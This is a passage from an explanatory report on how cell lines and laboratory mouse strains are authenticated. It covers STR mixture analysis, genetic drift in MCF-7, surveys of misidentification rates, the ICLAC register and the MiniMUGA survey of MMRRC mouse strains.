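Another possible explanation was microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that makes repeats grow or shrink as cells divide. It typically changes an allele by one repeat, and eight of the 11 extra alleles are one repeat away from one of CHP-212's own. The other three (32.2 at D21S11, 11 at Penta E and 13 at Penta D) are harder to explain this way because they are all at least three repeats away. CHP-212 was also considered a stable line, although the laboratory could not yet rule out instability.

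The laboratory advised the customer to have a mixture analysis. For this, the analysts added weak peaks that the software had not called, then searched CLASTR using the Masters (vs. reference) formula. The sample contained every allele on record for NCI-H1299, a lung cancer line, which gave a score of 100%. NCI-H1299 accounts for all 11 extra alleles and for a weak peak of 9.3 at the locus TH01. The original 16-locus profile has a Tanabe score of only 68% against NCI-H1299, because most of CHP-212's alleles count as mismatches, so an ordinary Tanabe search with an 80% cut-off would have missed the contaminant.

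The Masters (vs. reference) formula is better for finding contaminants than for confirming identity. The more alleles a mixture contains, the more likely an unrelated line is to match it by chance, so a proposed contaminant should also account for the extra peaks. In 2024 and 2025, such searches identified a second human line in 23 of 42 cultures with inconclusive results. A search can fail if the contaminant has no public profile or if the extra DNA came from someone who handled the sample. Ralston and Haskayne recommend that people who work extensively with cell cultures keep their own STR profiles on record.

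The CHP-212 case is a good reason for papers to publish the full list of alleles. A reader who saw only "83%, related" could not detect the contamination.

### What an STR profile misses

A standard human STR kit copies only human DNA. If mouse cells get into a human culture, the profile can look normal even when the mouse cells are about to outgrow the human ones. Some kits therefore include primers for other species. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a test for mouse lines that includes two human loci to detect human contamination.

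Human contamination is also hard to detect in these peak traces when it falls below about 10%, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*. One reason is that the tube holds only about a nanogram of DNA, the amount in roughly 150 normal cells. A contaminant that makes up 1% of the culture therefore contributes the equivalent of one or two cells. Its peaks may also coincide with stutter from the main line.

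The timing of a test therefore matters. At the growth rates of HeLa and HepG2, a culture that starts with 0.01% HeLa takes about 17 days to reach 10%, and HeLa becomes the majority just over five days later. A laboratory could test the culture in the second week, get a clean result, and have mostly HeLa cells by the end of the fourth week.

An STR profile also cannot show which tissue a line came from. Every tissue in a person's body has essentially the same repeats, so M14, a line from a man's melanoma, matches a line from his white blood cells. An STR test would not reveal a swap between the two.

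A genuine line can also fail to match its reference. In seven of the 369 sets that Capes-Davis and colleagues examined, at least one profile scored below 80% against its reference. Many of the lines in these sets have microsatellite instability, including Jurkat and CCRF-CEM, two widely used leukaemia lines. Because real contamination can produce similar scores, a laboratory should not assume that instability explains a poor match. The Assay Guidance Manual suggests growing new cultures from single cells. If their profiles differ, the original was probably a mixture, but if each develops the same extra peaks again, the line is probably unstable. The laboratory can also test its earliest frozen vial to see whether the extra peaks were there from the start.

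### Lines with no reference

Most cell lines have no public STR profile to compare against. The Cellosaurus database had profiles for 10,073 of its 168,970 cell lines, or 6%, in June 2026 (Cellosaurus, 2026). Its lines come from 904 species, but it has profiles only for human, mouse and dog lines. Even if all the profiles were human, they would cover just 8% of the human lines. Coverage was also about 6% in August 2022, when the database had 8,273 profiles for 139,592 lines.

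These figures overstate the problem for most users, because popular lines are much more likely to have profiles. Only 5.5% of the samples that clients sent to Ralston and Haskayne for authentication in 2024 had no public reference, and 7% in 2025. Users can also check an engineered line against its parent's profile, since both come from the same donor. The lack of reference profiles is more serious for laboratories that create their own lines, but they can at least compare each new profile with their earlier ones. *STRprofiler* describes free software that does this for thousands of profiles in seconds.

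A cell line's public profile may come from a contaminant, as it does for WISH. The only way to rule this out is to test the donor. ASN-0002 recommends comparing a fresh sample from the donor, the original biopsy and the cell line.

Hardly anyone does this. None of the 32 primary cultures (cells grown directly from tissue) that Ralston and Haskayne received in 2024 and 2025 met that standard. For 28 of them, the client asked only for a profile, with nothing to compare it to. The other four came with samples of the biopsy but not of the donor. Most lines from before 2000 can no longer be checked this way because nobody kept the tissue.

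M14 is an exception. Researchers had long used a line called MDA-MB-435 as a model of breast cancer in women. It had no Y version of amelogenin, as expected of a line from a woman, but it was actually M14, a line from a man that had lost much of its Y chromosome. In 2014 researchers settled the origin of M14 by matching it to blood serum that the patient had given in 1975.

### Other identity tests

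Three other tests cover some of these gaps. Barcoding reads part of CO1, a mitochondrial gene that differs between species, and compares it with a public database. A SNP panel reads single letters of DNA that vary between people. Most of these sites have only two common versions, so a panel needs many more sites than an STR kit. It is still a good alternative for lines with unstable repeats. Karyotyping, which Nelson-Rees used to identify HeLa, examines whole chromosomes under a microscope.

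| Test | Tells species apart | Tells donors apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STR profile | Only with extra primers | Yes | Unreliable if repeats are unstable |
| CO1 barcode | Yes | No | Usually finds only the most common species in a mixture |
| SNP panel | Only with extra probes | Yes | No agreed standard as of 2016 |
| Karyotype | Yes | Sometimes | Slow, and needs an expert |

Barcoding is better at identifying the species of a pure culture than at detecting a contaminant. When Ralston and Haskayne checked the method in their own laboratory, insect cells were the only contaminant they could distinguish from a mammalian line. For mixtures, a PCR test with species-specific primers is usually more suitable, though it detects only the species those primers target. A laboratory that grows both human and animal lines should probably use such a test alongside STR profiling.

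### Genuine MCF-7 cells that respond differently to drugs

The 13 standard loci make up less than 0.0004% of the genome, so a line can change substantially without changing its STR profile. For example, the two sets of MCF-7 cells that Kleensang and colleagues compared had the same STR profile but responded differently to estradiol.

In *Genetic and transcriptional evolution alters cancer cell line drug response* (2018), Ben-David, Siranosian and colleagues compared 27 versions of MCF-7 to study how large such differences can be. Nineteen had undergone no drug treatment or genetic modification. Seven had a modification that biologists generally consider harmless, such as an added marker gene. The last, version M, came from cells that had grown in mice after treatment with an anti-estrogen drug.

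The versions differed in genes that matter for breast cancer. PTEN, which normally restrains tumour growth, was deleted in 17 versions and intact in ten. The estrogen receptor gene, ESR1, had extra copies in 12, missing copies in six and no change in nine. PTEN is on chromosome 10 and ESR1 is on chromosome 6. None of the 13 standard STR loci is on either chromosome, so an identity test would not detect the loss of these genes. The versions also grew at different speeds, with doubling times from 22 to 78 hours.

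The team then exposed each version to 321 compounds at a single dose. Fifty-five compounds cut growth by more than half in at least one version. Of these, 48 (87%) cut growth by less than 20% in at least one other version. *Multilevel classification framework for breast cancer cell selection* gives the share as almost 75%, but the original counts give 87%. Under a stricter rule requiring at least two sensitive and two resistant versions, the figure was 33 of 42 compounds (79%).

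Measurement error does not explain most of the differences in drug response between versions of a cell line. Repeated tests of the same version gave very similar results (a correlation of 0.97), and drugs that work in the same way tended to affect the same versions. Differences in growth rate explained little. Some results also made biological sense. The Broad Institute's *Cancer cell lines evolve in ways that affect how they respond* reports, for example, that versions without the estrogen receptor were less sensitive to tamoxifen, which acts on it.

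The 87% figure counts a compound if any one of the 27 versions resists it, so testing more versions can raise the figure but never lower it. It is therefore not the chance that two laboratories will disagree about a drug. Unusual versions may also have raised the figure. Version M and another version, Q, were the most resistant to treatment in general, and together they could meet even the stricter requirement for two resistant versions.

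The team also investigated why versions diverge. They tagged individual MCF-7 cells with DNA barcodes and grew them under five sets of conditions, with five replicates of each. Descendants of the same cells tended to prosper in every replicate of a given condition. If chance had been responsible, different cells should have prospered in each replicate. The original culture evidently contained a mixture of subtly different MCF-7 cells, and the growth conditions selected among them. Starting again from a single cell solves the problem only temporarily, because cultures that the team grew from single cells also acquired and lost mutations over 8–14 months.

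*Genomic and phenotypic stability of fusion-driven pediatric sarcoma cell lines* (Kasan, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) partly replicated the drug result and found that it does not apply equally to every line. The researchers grew five versions each of MCF-7 and HeLa, and 11 of A-673, under the same conditions and tested ten drugs on them. A-673 comes from Ewing sarcoma, a childhood cancer typically driven by a single fused gene. The MCF-7 and HeLa versions varied more in their responses than the A-673 versions did. The median correlation between versions was 0.88 for MCF-7, 0.87 for HeLa and 0.94 for A-673. Even among MCF-7 versions, the drugs that worked best on one usually worked best on the others, so the variation is less alarming than the 87% suggests. However, the sample was small, and three of the five MCF-7 versions were the same purchased stock after 0, 6 and 12 months.

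Kasan and colleagues also report that all 11 A-673 versions shared 98.9% of their protein-altering variants, against 35% in the earlier MCF-7 study. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Kasan's team used a chip that reads known variable sites, where the donor would have inherited many of the variants. The MCF-7 team sequenced cancer-related genes and could find new mutations. Gene activity is a fairer comparison, because Kasan's team measured it in the same way for all three lines. Between the two most dissimilar versions of each line, 5 gene transcripts differed in A-673, 108 in MCF-7 and 380 in HeLa. Ewing sarcoma lines also varied among themselves. After a year in culture, 219 transcripts had changed in SK-ES-1, while TC-71 changed the least of the five lines tested. A matching STR profile is therefore a better guide to behaviour for some lines than for others,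 and a laboratory can tell which kind it has only by comparing its current cells with an early frozen vial.

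## How often cell lines are misidentified

Once laboratories could tell any two donors apart, they could test every cell line in a collection, not just those suspected of being HeLa. They have found error rates from about 4% to 46%. Much of that spread depends on who supplied the samples and what the laboratories counted as an error.

### Lines from the people who established them

The best-known early survey, *Widespread intraspecies cross-contamination of human tumor cell lines arising at source* (MacLeod, Dirks and colleagues, 1999), came from the DSMZ, a German cell bank. It tested 252 consecutive human lines, nearly all from tumours, that their originators had sent to the DSMZ and five other repositories. Testing consecutive lines prevented the team from selecting suspicious ones. Forty-five lines (18%) were actually other cells, and 27 of the 93 originators had supplied at least one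 of them. The contaminant was human in 42 of the 45 cases. Earlier surveys had mostly found animal cells, which the team attributed to older methods being poor at distinguishing one human line from another.

Five of the lines were supposed to be normal cells that had spontaneously become able to divide forever, but all five were contaminants. One of them, ECV304, was at the time the most cited model of the cells that line human blood vessels. It is actually the bladder cancer line T-24. Normal human cells rarely become immortal unaided, so a culture that seems to have done so is worth testing before anyone accepts the result.

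The team regarded 18% as a lower limit because many older lines were no longer available for comparison, and most users get their cells from someone other than the originator. A later DSMZ analysis, which Souren and colleagues summarise, supports the second reason. It covered 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines that the bank received from 290 laboratories between 1990 and 2014. Over that period, contamination fell from 15% to 6% among lines from their originators or certified cell banks, but stayed at 14–18% among lines from other sources, such as a neighbouring laboratory.

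### The Chinese surveys

Three surveys from China reported higher rates. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic profiling reveals an alarming rate of cross-contamination among human cell lines*, tested 380 samples from 113 sources and found 95 (25%) to be false. Most of the errors were in lines that Chinese laboratories had established. Of 69 samples of these lines, 59 (86%) were false, and nearly all of those were HeLa or an apparent hybrid of HeLa with another cell. Among the other 311 samples, 36 (12%) were false, a lower rate than the DSMZ's 1999 figure for originators.

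The 59 false samples represented only 30 distinct lines. If a line has been HeLa from the start, every laboratory that receives it has HeLa, so a survey that counts samples will count the same original error many times.

The same cell bank in Wuhan then tested samples it received in 2014–2016. *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reported errors in 128 of 278 samples (46%). The error rate was slightly lower than before for lines established in China, at 73%, but almost tripled for lines from abroad, to 33%.

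It is hard to believe that Chinese cell culture got that much worse in a few years. The second survey drew on 28 institutes instead of 113 sources, about ten samples from each instead of three, so a few careless institutes could have had a large effect. Some of its errors are also less certain than others:

- The team classed 20 samples as non-human because the human STR test gave no result, but confirmed the species of only two. Leaving out the other 18 would lower the rate to 42%.
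- Subtracting the Chinese and foreign lines from the total leaves 12 errors among 14 samples for which the team could find no original description. For some of these, it is unclear what the right answer would have been.
- The reference databases held only nine loci. On those nine, two unrelated lines, HCCC-9810 and Calu-6, matched at 89%. On 21 loci they matched at 48%.

None of this would bring 46% down to anything comfortable. Huang and colleagues found at least one error at 22 of the 28 institutes.

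Bian, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Combination of Species Identification and STR Profiling Identifies Cross-contaminated Cells*, found a lower figure, 99 of 482 lines (20.5%), in samples from a cell bank in Beijing and its customers. They attribute the difference from the Wuhan surveys partly to their counting samples with the same name and profile as one line. This rule may matter less than it seems, because it merges duplicates of correctly identified samples as well as misidentified ones. Among the Chinese-established lines in the second Wuhan survey, it would lower the error rate only from 73% to roughly 69%. The source of the cells probably matters more. The Beijing collection included 18 lines that were unlikely to fail because the bank had established them itself and checked them against the patients' preserved tissue.

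Bian's team also ran a species test, which most customers do not order, on every line. Of 386 lines with a correct STR profile, three also contained animal cells, too few to change the total much.

The Wuhan bank later reported a misidentification rate of 24.1% for 2019 and claimed an improvement. According to Souren and colleagues, most of that improvement came from a growing share of samples from companies. The rate for samples from Chinese hospitals was still about 45%.

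### What one testing company found in 2024 and 2025

The newest figures come from NorthGene, a British company that tests cells for paying customers. Ralston and Haskayne report on 1,328 samples of immortalised human lines (lines that can divide indefinitely) sent for authentication in 2024 and 2025. They classed a sample as misidentified if it did not match its reference. If the match score was between 59% and 80%, they called the result inconclusive and checked the sample for a second human line.

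| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Inconclusive | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Inconclusive, then confirmed as contaminated | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Adding the first and last rows gives error rates of 6.5% in 2024 and 4.0% in 2025. Counting every inconclusive sample as contaminated would raise these rates to 8.3% and 4.8%.

The apparent improvement from 2024 to 2025 rests on few cases. The published percentages imply that about 39 of 830 samples were misidentified in 2024 and about 12 of 500 in 2025. If the samples were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a customer may send several vials of one misidentified line, and the mix of customers can change from year to year.

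The customers are also not typical laboratories, which could bias the rates in either direction. People who routinely pay for authentication are probably careful in other ways, which would lower the rates. But some customers may send a line because it has started to behave oddly, which would raise them. Ralston and Haskayne acknowledge both effects and cannot say which is larger. Most of their samples came from western Europe, so the figures are weak evidence about the hospitals in the Chinese surveys.

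NorthGene sells the tests that the paper recommends, so it gains if the problem looks serious. There is little reason to suspect that the paper's rates are inflated, since they are far below the ones usually quoted. The commercial interest is a better reason for caution about the paper's conclusion that errors are "likely significantly more prevalent" in laboratories that do not send samples. That conclusion may well be true, but samples from customers cannot establish it.

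The NorthGene rates are also low because they mostly measure new mix-ups, while the Chinese surveys also counted inherited ones. None of the bad samples belonged to a line on ICLAC's register of false lines, so Ralston and Haskayne infer that the mix-ups probably happened in the laboratories growing the cells. But a line such as WISH would pass NorthGene's test, because its public profile is that of its contaminant. In Bian's survey, other human cells had replaced 70 lines, of which 29 were already on the register or in published reports. As a rough correction, leaving out those 29 gives an error rate of about 15%, still well over twice NorthGene's.

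| Survey | Who supplied the cells | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLeod and colleagues | Originators of the lines | Cross-contamination | 18% of 252 lines |
| Ye and colleagues | 113 Chinese sources | False identity, old or new | 25% of 380 samples |
| Huang and colleagues | 28 Chinese institutes | False identity or mixture, plus samples with no human result | 46% of 278 samples |
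| Bian and colleagues | A Beijing cell bank and its customers | False identity, wrong species or mixture | 20.5% of 482 lines |
| Ralston and Haskayne | Paying customers, mostly in western Europe | Mismatch with the reference, or a second human line | About 5.6% of 1,328 samples |

### Where "15% to 36%" comes from

Articles on this subject often say that between 15% and 36% of cell lines are false. Hughes, Marshall and colleagues (2007), in *The costs of using unauthenticated, over-passaged cell lines*, gave another common version of the range, 18–36%, and attributed it to submissions to major repositories over the previous decade.

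The 18% is the DSMZ's result from 1999. The origin of the 36% is less certain, but the most likely source is a 1984 study by Bharati Hukku and colleagues at a testing laboratory in Detroit. Huang's team describes its own 46% as 1.3 times the rate in that study, which implies about 35%. Masters and colleagues cited estimates of "up to 36%" from national testing services in their influential 2001 paper on STR profiles, and Lab Manager mistakenly credits the figure to DNA profiling by Masters's team.

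High rates of misidentification were normal at the time. *Identification of cells in culture* (Stulberg, Peterson and Simpson, 1976) examined 246 cultures that laboratories had submitted for testing and found that nearly 30% were wrongly designated. Cells of another species had contaminated 14% of the cultures, and 25% of the human lines were HeLa. Peterson also co-authored the 1984 study.

The Detroit laboratory then published a much lower rate, which hardly anyone quotes. Kaplan and Hukku (1998), in *Cell Line Characterization and Authentication*, report cross-contamination in 166 of the 2,376 lines they had received since 1990, or 7%. Their sample was far larger than the earlier ones, and their paper appeared nine years before Hughes and colleagues gave their range, so 7% should have been the starting point for anyone who wanted a figure from a testing service in the 1990s. The rate may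 have fallen because laboratories improved, or because the service attracted more customers who tested routinely. The 1976 count also included mislabelled cultures, which the later one may not have.

The lower end of the range, 15%, may also come from the DSMZ, which found that rate among leukaemia and lymphoma lines from originators and cell banks early in its long survey. Promega, which sells STR kits, gives 15–20% on its page *Doing Good Science*.

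People have also introduced errors when repeating these figures. Lab Manager reports that a second DSMZ survey, of blood-cell lines, found contamination in 45 of 326 submissions, or "17.9%", but 45 of 326 is 13.8%. The 17.9% matches the other survey's result, 45 of 252, so the article seems to have mixed the two. It then extrapolates to an overall rate "probably greater than 20%". Biocompare's *Avoiding Tissue Culture Contamination with Other Cell Types* repeats the 18–36% range and still places the submissions "in the last decade", which a reader today would take to mean the 2010s or 2020s.

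The range joins a result from the 1990s to what is probably one from the early 1980s, and both came from cells that people had sent to a repository or testing service, so it does not describe laboratories in general today. Some groups of laboratories do have rates that high or higher, as the figures for borrowed lines and Chinese hospitals show, and so do some fields. Biocompare describes a 2008 study of 40 thyroid cancer lines that found only 23 different profiles, and many of the contaminants were not thyroid cells. For a European laboratory that buys from a cell bank and tests regularly, about 5% is a better guess, though nobody has sampled laboratories at random to check it.

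### Why the ICLAC register cannot give a rate

The register began with *Check your cultures! A list of cross-contaminated or misidentified cell lines* (Capes-Davis, Theodosopoulos and colleagues, 2010), which collected 360 false lines from 68 publications so that researchers could look up their own. After ICLAC was founded in 2012, it took over the list. Version 11, from June 2021, had 576 entries (ICLAC, *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines*, 2021), and the current version, 14, has 608 (ICLAC, *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines*, 2026). No authentic stock is known for 560 of these, while authentic cells have been found for the other 48. HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries, followed by T-24 in 21 and M14 in 18. In 84 entries the contaminant is unknown.

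A line is added to the register only after someone reports it and the committee's volunteers find the case strong. ICLAC gives the example of a human line that looks false but has no STR profile for comparison, which has to wait for better data. This protects genuine lines from a damaging accusation, but the register therefore omits lines that are probably false.

Version 14 of the register came out on 15 February 2026, almost two years after version 13. ICLAC's *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines Version 14 Release Notes* (2026) lists 15 additions, none with known authentic stock. They include three lines named OC 314, OC 315 and OC 316, and four from the COLO series. Two more lines, BS-C-1 and LSTM-AP-61, went onto an internal list of cases that need more data. The register had previously named COLO 704, one of the additions, as the contaminant of another line, COLO 720E. After deciding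 that COLO 704 was itself misidentified, the committee changed the entry to "COLO 684 or COLO 685".

Dividing 608 by the 168,970 lines in Cellosaurus gives 0.4%, but this is meaningless as a misidentification rate because nobody has tested most of those lines. The register also counts names, so HEp-2 is one entry no matter how many labs have it. And it misses most mix-ups that affect only some stocks of a line. Bian's team found that a customer's culture of the pancreatic cancer line SW1990 was really the bowel cancer line HCT-8, while the Beijing bank's own SW1990 was authentic. Of the 70 replaced lines in that survey, only 15 were on the register at the time. Researchers should stop using a listed line under its old name, but they still have to test their cells if the line isn't listed.

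## Whether laboratory mice and other strains match their names

The name of a human cell line mainly identifies the donor of the cells. The name of an engineered mouse strain indicates its ancestry, the colony that supplied it and its genetic modification, so a mouse can match part of its name and not the rest. In a 2026 survey, about half of the samples from US public repositories did not fully match their names. That rate is higher than almost any found for cell lines, though many of the errors are smaller.

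### What a strain name means

NIH's *Reproducibility of Rodent Models for Human Disease* gives the example of a strain called C3Fe.129-Sox10tm1Weg/Mmnc. Each part has a fixed meaning under the international naming rules:

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C3Fe | The background, here the substrain C3HeB/FeJ, which supplies nearly all of the genome |
| . (full stop) | The strain is congenic: breeders moved a mutation onto this background by repeated crossing |
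| 129 | The donor, the family of strains that the mutation came from |
| Sox10tm1Weg | The engineered change, the first targeted mutation of the gene Sox10 from the laboratory with the code Weg |
| Mmnc | The repository that keeps the strain, in North Carolina |

In a mouse strain's name, "B6.129", with a period, means that breeders have replaced nearly all of the 129 genome with that of C57BL/6, while "B6;129", with a semicolon, means only that the strain is some mixture of the two.

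Such mixtures are common because of how researchers make knockouts, which are mice with a chosen gene disabled. *Streamlined computational pipeline for genetic background characterization of genetically engineered mice* describes the usual method. Researchers alter the gene in embryonic stem cells and inject those cells into an early embryo from a strain with a different coat colour. The resulting animals have patchy coats, which show roughly how much of the body grew from the altered cells. Stem cells from 129 mice are especially good at producing sperm and eggs, and laboratories have made over 5,000 knockout lines from them. Anyone who wants the mutation in C57BL/6 mice then has to breed out the rest of the 129 genome.

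### How much donor DNA remains

Breeders move a mutation from a donor strain into a recipient strain by backcrossing. They mate a carrier of the mutation with an ordinary mouse of the recipient strain, keep the pups that inherit the mutation, and mate those with the recipient strain again. After the first cross, half of each pup's alleles come from the donor strain. Each backcross halves that share on average, so after *n* backcrosses the expected donor share is (1/2)^(*n*+1).

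After five backcrosses, an expected (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, of the alleles still come from the donor strain. After ten, the share is (1/2)¹¹, or 0.05%. By convention, a strain is fully congenic at generation ten, but the first cross counts as generation one, so the strain has had only nine backcrosses and the expected share is 0.1%. If a paper gives the number five without explaining whether it includes the first cross, the expected share could be 1.6% or 3.1%.

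The formula does not apply to DNA near the mutation. *Improving laboratory animal genetic reporting* (Teboul, Amos-Landgraf and colleagues, 2024) points out that breeders keep only carriers, so they also keep whatever lies next to the mutated gene. Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome in centimorgans, and two sites one centimorgan apart are separated in about 1% of sperm or eggs. After ten backcrosses, donor DNA therefore extends about 10 centimorgans on each side of the mutation on average. That is roughly 20 centimorgans in a genome of about 1,400, on one of the two copies, or 0.7% of all alleles. This region probably contains a few hundred genes and contributes more than ten times as much donor DNA as the rest of the genome.

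The Y chromosome is another exception. If breeders always mate carrier males with recipient females, every son gets his father's Y chromosome, so the Y still comes entirely from the donor strain after ten backcrosses. For example, a DNA test of the Sox10 strain confirmed that it was highly congenic, but also showed that nobody had ever backcrossed it to a male of the recipient strain.

Many colonies never reach ten generations, or lose their purity afterwards. Researchers usually delete a gene in a single tissue by crossing two separately engineered lines. Benavides and colleagues (2020) warn in *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats* that such crosses are making undefined mixed backgrounds more common.

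In Science Media Centre Spain's *Many of the mouse models used in laboratories show inconsistencies*, Lluís Montoliu, a geneticist at Spain's National Biotechnology Centre, describes how mice come to be mislabelled. A laboratory crosses strain A with strain B to combine two mutations, and a collaborator adds a third by crossing the result with strain C. Someone later expands the colony by mating it with A mice, and publishes the animals as strain A. In the simplest case, the pups of an A–B hybrid and a C mouse get a quarter of their alleles from A. Two crosses to A raise that to 81%, and the other 19% come from B and C.

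### How the MiniMUGA array works

Researchers at the University of North Carolina (UNC) developed MiniMUGA, a genetic test for mice, under a contract with the company Neogen. The test is a chip with more than 11,000 probes, each of which binds a chosen piece of DNA. Most of the probes test single-letter differences (SNPs). At each SNP, the chip measures a separate signal for each version of the letter. If only one version gives a signal, the mouse's two copies are the same, and if both do, it has one of each.

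Blanchard, Sigmon and colleagues (2024), in *The updated mouse universal genotyping array bioinformatic pipeline improves genetic QC*, checked the array's 10,819 SNP markers on 8,559 good samples. They rated 8,929 markers (82.5%) as reliable in any genetic background and 1,118 as too poor to use.

To identify the background, software compares the reliable markers with reference profiles for 242 inbred strains. It first picks the strain that accounts for most of the sample, then a second strain to account for what remains. It divides each chromosome into stretches where neighbouring markers fit the same strain, and adds up their lengths to estimate each strain's share. The original version also counted markers at which the two strains do not differ, which overestimated the main strain's share by 18% on average. The error was largest in the most mixed animals, which users would most want to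 detect.

Substrains are harder to tell apart because they differ only by mutations that arose in the past 5 to 70 years. The designers therefore included 3,254 markers for such mutations, each with a version that occurs in one family of related strains and in no other classical laboratory strain. Finding that version is good evidence that the substrain contributed to the mouse. Its absence is weaker evidence that the substrain did not contribute, because a recent mutation may not have spread through the whole colony. Blanchard and colleagues also advise caution when the only evidence for a substrain is a single copy of such a version at one marker. The markers are unreliable for mice with recent wild ancestry, since 9% of these versions also occur in strains derived from wild mice.

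The remaining probes detect constructs, pieces of foreign DNA that genetic engineers commonly use. The software adds up the signals from each construct's probes and classifies the construct as present if the total is above an upper threshold, absent if it is below a lower one, and questionable if it is in between. A positive result does not show where in the genome the construct is. Laura Reinholdt of the Jackson Laboratory, a large mouse breeder and repository in Maine, told NIH that other methods are useful for locating the construct and for examining the engineered gene itself.

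The array also works less well for mice of mixed ancestry like Montoliu's, because its report allows for only two backgrounds and marks DNA from a third as unexplained.

### The survey of 341 strains

In a survey published in *Science* on 14 May 2026, Fernando Pardo-Manuel de Villena of UNC and his colleagues used MiniMUGA to test 611 samples from 341 strains in the Mutant Mouse Resource and Research Centers (MMRRC), a network of four US repositories funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network has filled more than 20,000 orders, according to *The MMRRC as translational infrastructure for biomedical research* (Magnuson, Murray and colleagues, 2026). *The Mutant Mouse Resource and Research Center (MMRRC)* (Amos-Landgraf, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) had assured researchers that they could rely on the network's mice to produce reproducible results.

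Beckwith reports in *Improved genetic quality control required to ensure mouse models’ rigor* that the engineered mutation was generally present. But half of the samples differed in some way from what the strain's official name implied, and only about 20% of the strains fully matched their names.

Those two figures differ partly because one counts samples and the other counts strains, and a strain with two samples has two chances to fail. But the team tested 1.8 samples per strain on average, so if half of the samples failed at random, every sample would still pass in about 30% of strains. Samples from the same strain also tend to share faults, which would bring that figure closer to 50%. The 20% must therefore also reflect a stricter standard. UNC School of Medicine describes a procedure that combines several samples per strain, estimates how replicable the genome is, and sorts strains into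 seven types. A strain whose animals still differ from one another could score poorly on such a measure even if each mouse fitted a loosely worded name.

Most of the mismatches involved the wrong substrain, the wrong type of strain or a construct missing from the name. Some were harmless or even welcome. Certain strains were more uniform than their names indicated, so a laboratory that ordered one as a mixture would have received better material than it expected. Other strains had unexpected genetic variation or constructs, which could change the result of an experiment.

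Several members of the team developed MiniMUGA, the test the team recommends, so they have an interest in it. But the survey also reflects badly on repositories that some members help to run, and they seem to have little reason to exaggerate that. The team blames the mismatches on a lack of cheap and accessible tests, not on fundamental failures of past research. This seems fair for substrains, which older arrays were not designed to separate. It is less convincing for strains that were not backcrossed enough, because mouse researchers have had genotyping arrays for more than twenty years.

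### When a mismatch changes the result

UNC Health reports that the survey found DNA for Cre and for fluorescent proteins, and warns of the consequences if researchers do not know it is there. Cre is an enzyme that cuts out any DNA between two short target sequences. To delete a gene only in the liver, a researcher mates a mouse that makes Cre only in the liver with a "floxed" mouse, whose copies of the gene sit between those sequences. A floxed mouse with an undeclared Cre could lose the gene in the wrong tissues, and control mice could lose it too. An undeclared fluorescent protein could make unlabelled cells glow like the labelled ones.

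A wrong background can also matter a lot. Benavides and colleagues mention a mutation that causes only temporary diabetes in C57BL/6 mice but overt diabetes in C57BLKS mice. Whether a wrong background misleads researchers depends largely on the controls. If the mutant and control mice are littermates, both groups inherit the unexpected DNA, which mostly adds noise except in the region around the mutation. If the laboratory buys its controls from a supplier, any effect of the difference in background looks like an effect of the mutation. In *Genetic quality*, Yoshiki, Ballard and Perez (2022) recommend verifying the background partly to make sure that the controls are representative.

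*Insufficiently Defined Genetic Background Confounds Phenotypes in Transgenic Studies* describes an experiment in which researchers infected two groups of mice with malaria parasites. One group lacked TLR9, a gene involved in detecting microbes, and the other consisted of ordinary C57BL/6 mice. The knockouts differed in susceptibility, and some died. The researchers then crossed the two lines and bred new knockouts and controls from the offspring, so that both groups had the same mixture of genetic backgrounds. After infection with 10,000 parasitised blood cells, parasite levels did not differ significantly between the new groups and all the knockouts survived, so the original difference had apparently come from the genetic background.

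The same mistake can affect many studies. Rawle and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread discrepancy in Nnt genotypes and genetic backgrounds*, investigated why mice without the immune protein granzyme A gave results that seemed to contradict those from another granzyme A mutant. They sequenced the knockout mice and found that about 60% of the genome came from C57BL/6N and the rest from C57BL/6J. The original report had described the stem cells used to make the mice only as "C57BL/6". Many later studies had used pure C57BL/6J mice as controls, unaware that the knockouts differed from them in more than one gene.

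A new mutation in a standard strain can cause the same confusion without any crossing. The Transmitter's *Working with mice?* describes researchers who blamed poor immune cell development on two mutations they had introduced. When they could not replicate the result, they traced it to a third mutation, in the gene DOCK2, which had arisen unnoticed in a strain that laboratories use worldwide.

### Replies to the survey

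Francisco Javier Cubero and Yulia Nevzorova of the Complutense University of Madrid praised the survey, but they told Science Media Centre Spain that it implies a link between mismatched mice and faulty experiments without proving one. They are right, because the team tested DNA and did not repeat anyone's experiments. The malaria and granzyme cases show that a wrong background can mislead researchers, but estimating how often it does would require repeating a sample of published experiments on mismatched strains with properly matched controls.

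Cubero and Nevzorova also note that all the strains came from one US network. Colonies in academic laboratories could be better or worse, depending on how carefully each group breeds its mice. They seem more likely to be worse, because repositories stop genetic drift by freezing embryos and sperm, while errors have more chances to accumulate in a laboratory that keeps breeding its mice. Cubero and Nevzorova also doubt that every laboratory could afford to test its animals.

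The European Mouse Mutant Archive (EMMA), the public repository run by the research network INFRAFRONTIER, replied on 4 June. INFRAFRONTIER's *Response to Growing Discussion on Genetic Quality Control* (2026) welcomes the attention and argues that responsibility is shared, since a repository depends on what depositors tell it about a strain and users should validate the mice they receive. EMMA says that a substantial share of its strains come from an international consortium and from European mouse clinics, which followed standard procedures and paid strict attention to genetic background, but that strains from individual laboratories can have complicated or poorly documented histories.

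EMMA's second point is plausible, and comparing mismatch rates for the two groups would be an easy way to test it, but the reply gives no rates. The argument about shared responsibility has a practical weakness, because a depositor may not know that a strain is impure, and if users do the checking, each has to pay to find the same fault. A repository can test a strain once and publish the result for everyone. EMMA seems to accept some of this, since it is now planning background tests for selected strains. INFRAFRONTIER's *Better understanding of laboratory animal genetics will improve reproducibility* (2025) summarises an article in which EMMA's partners had already called for better training in genetics and more spending on characterising animals. The partners also helped to write LAG-R, a guideline for reporting an animal's genetics in papers.

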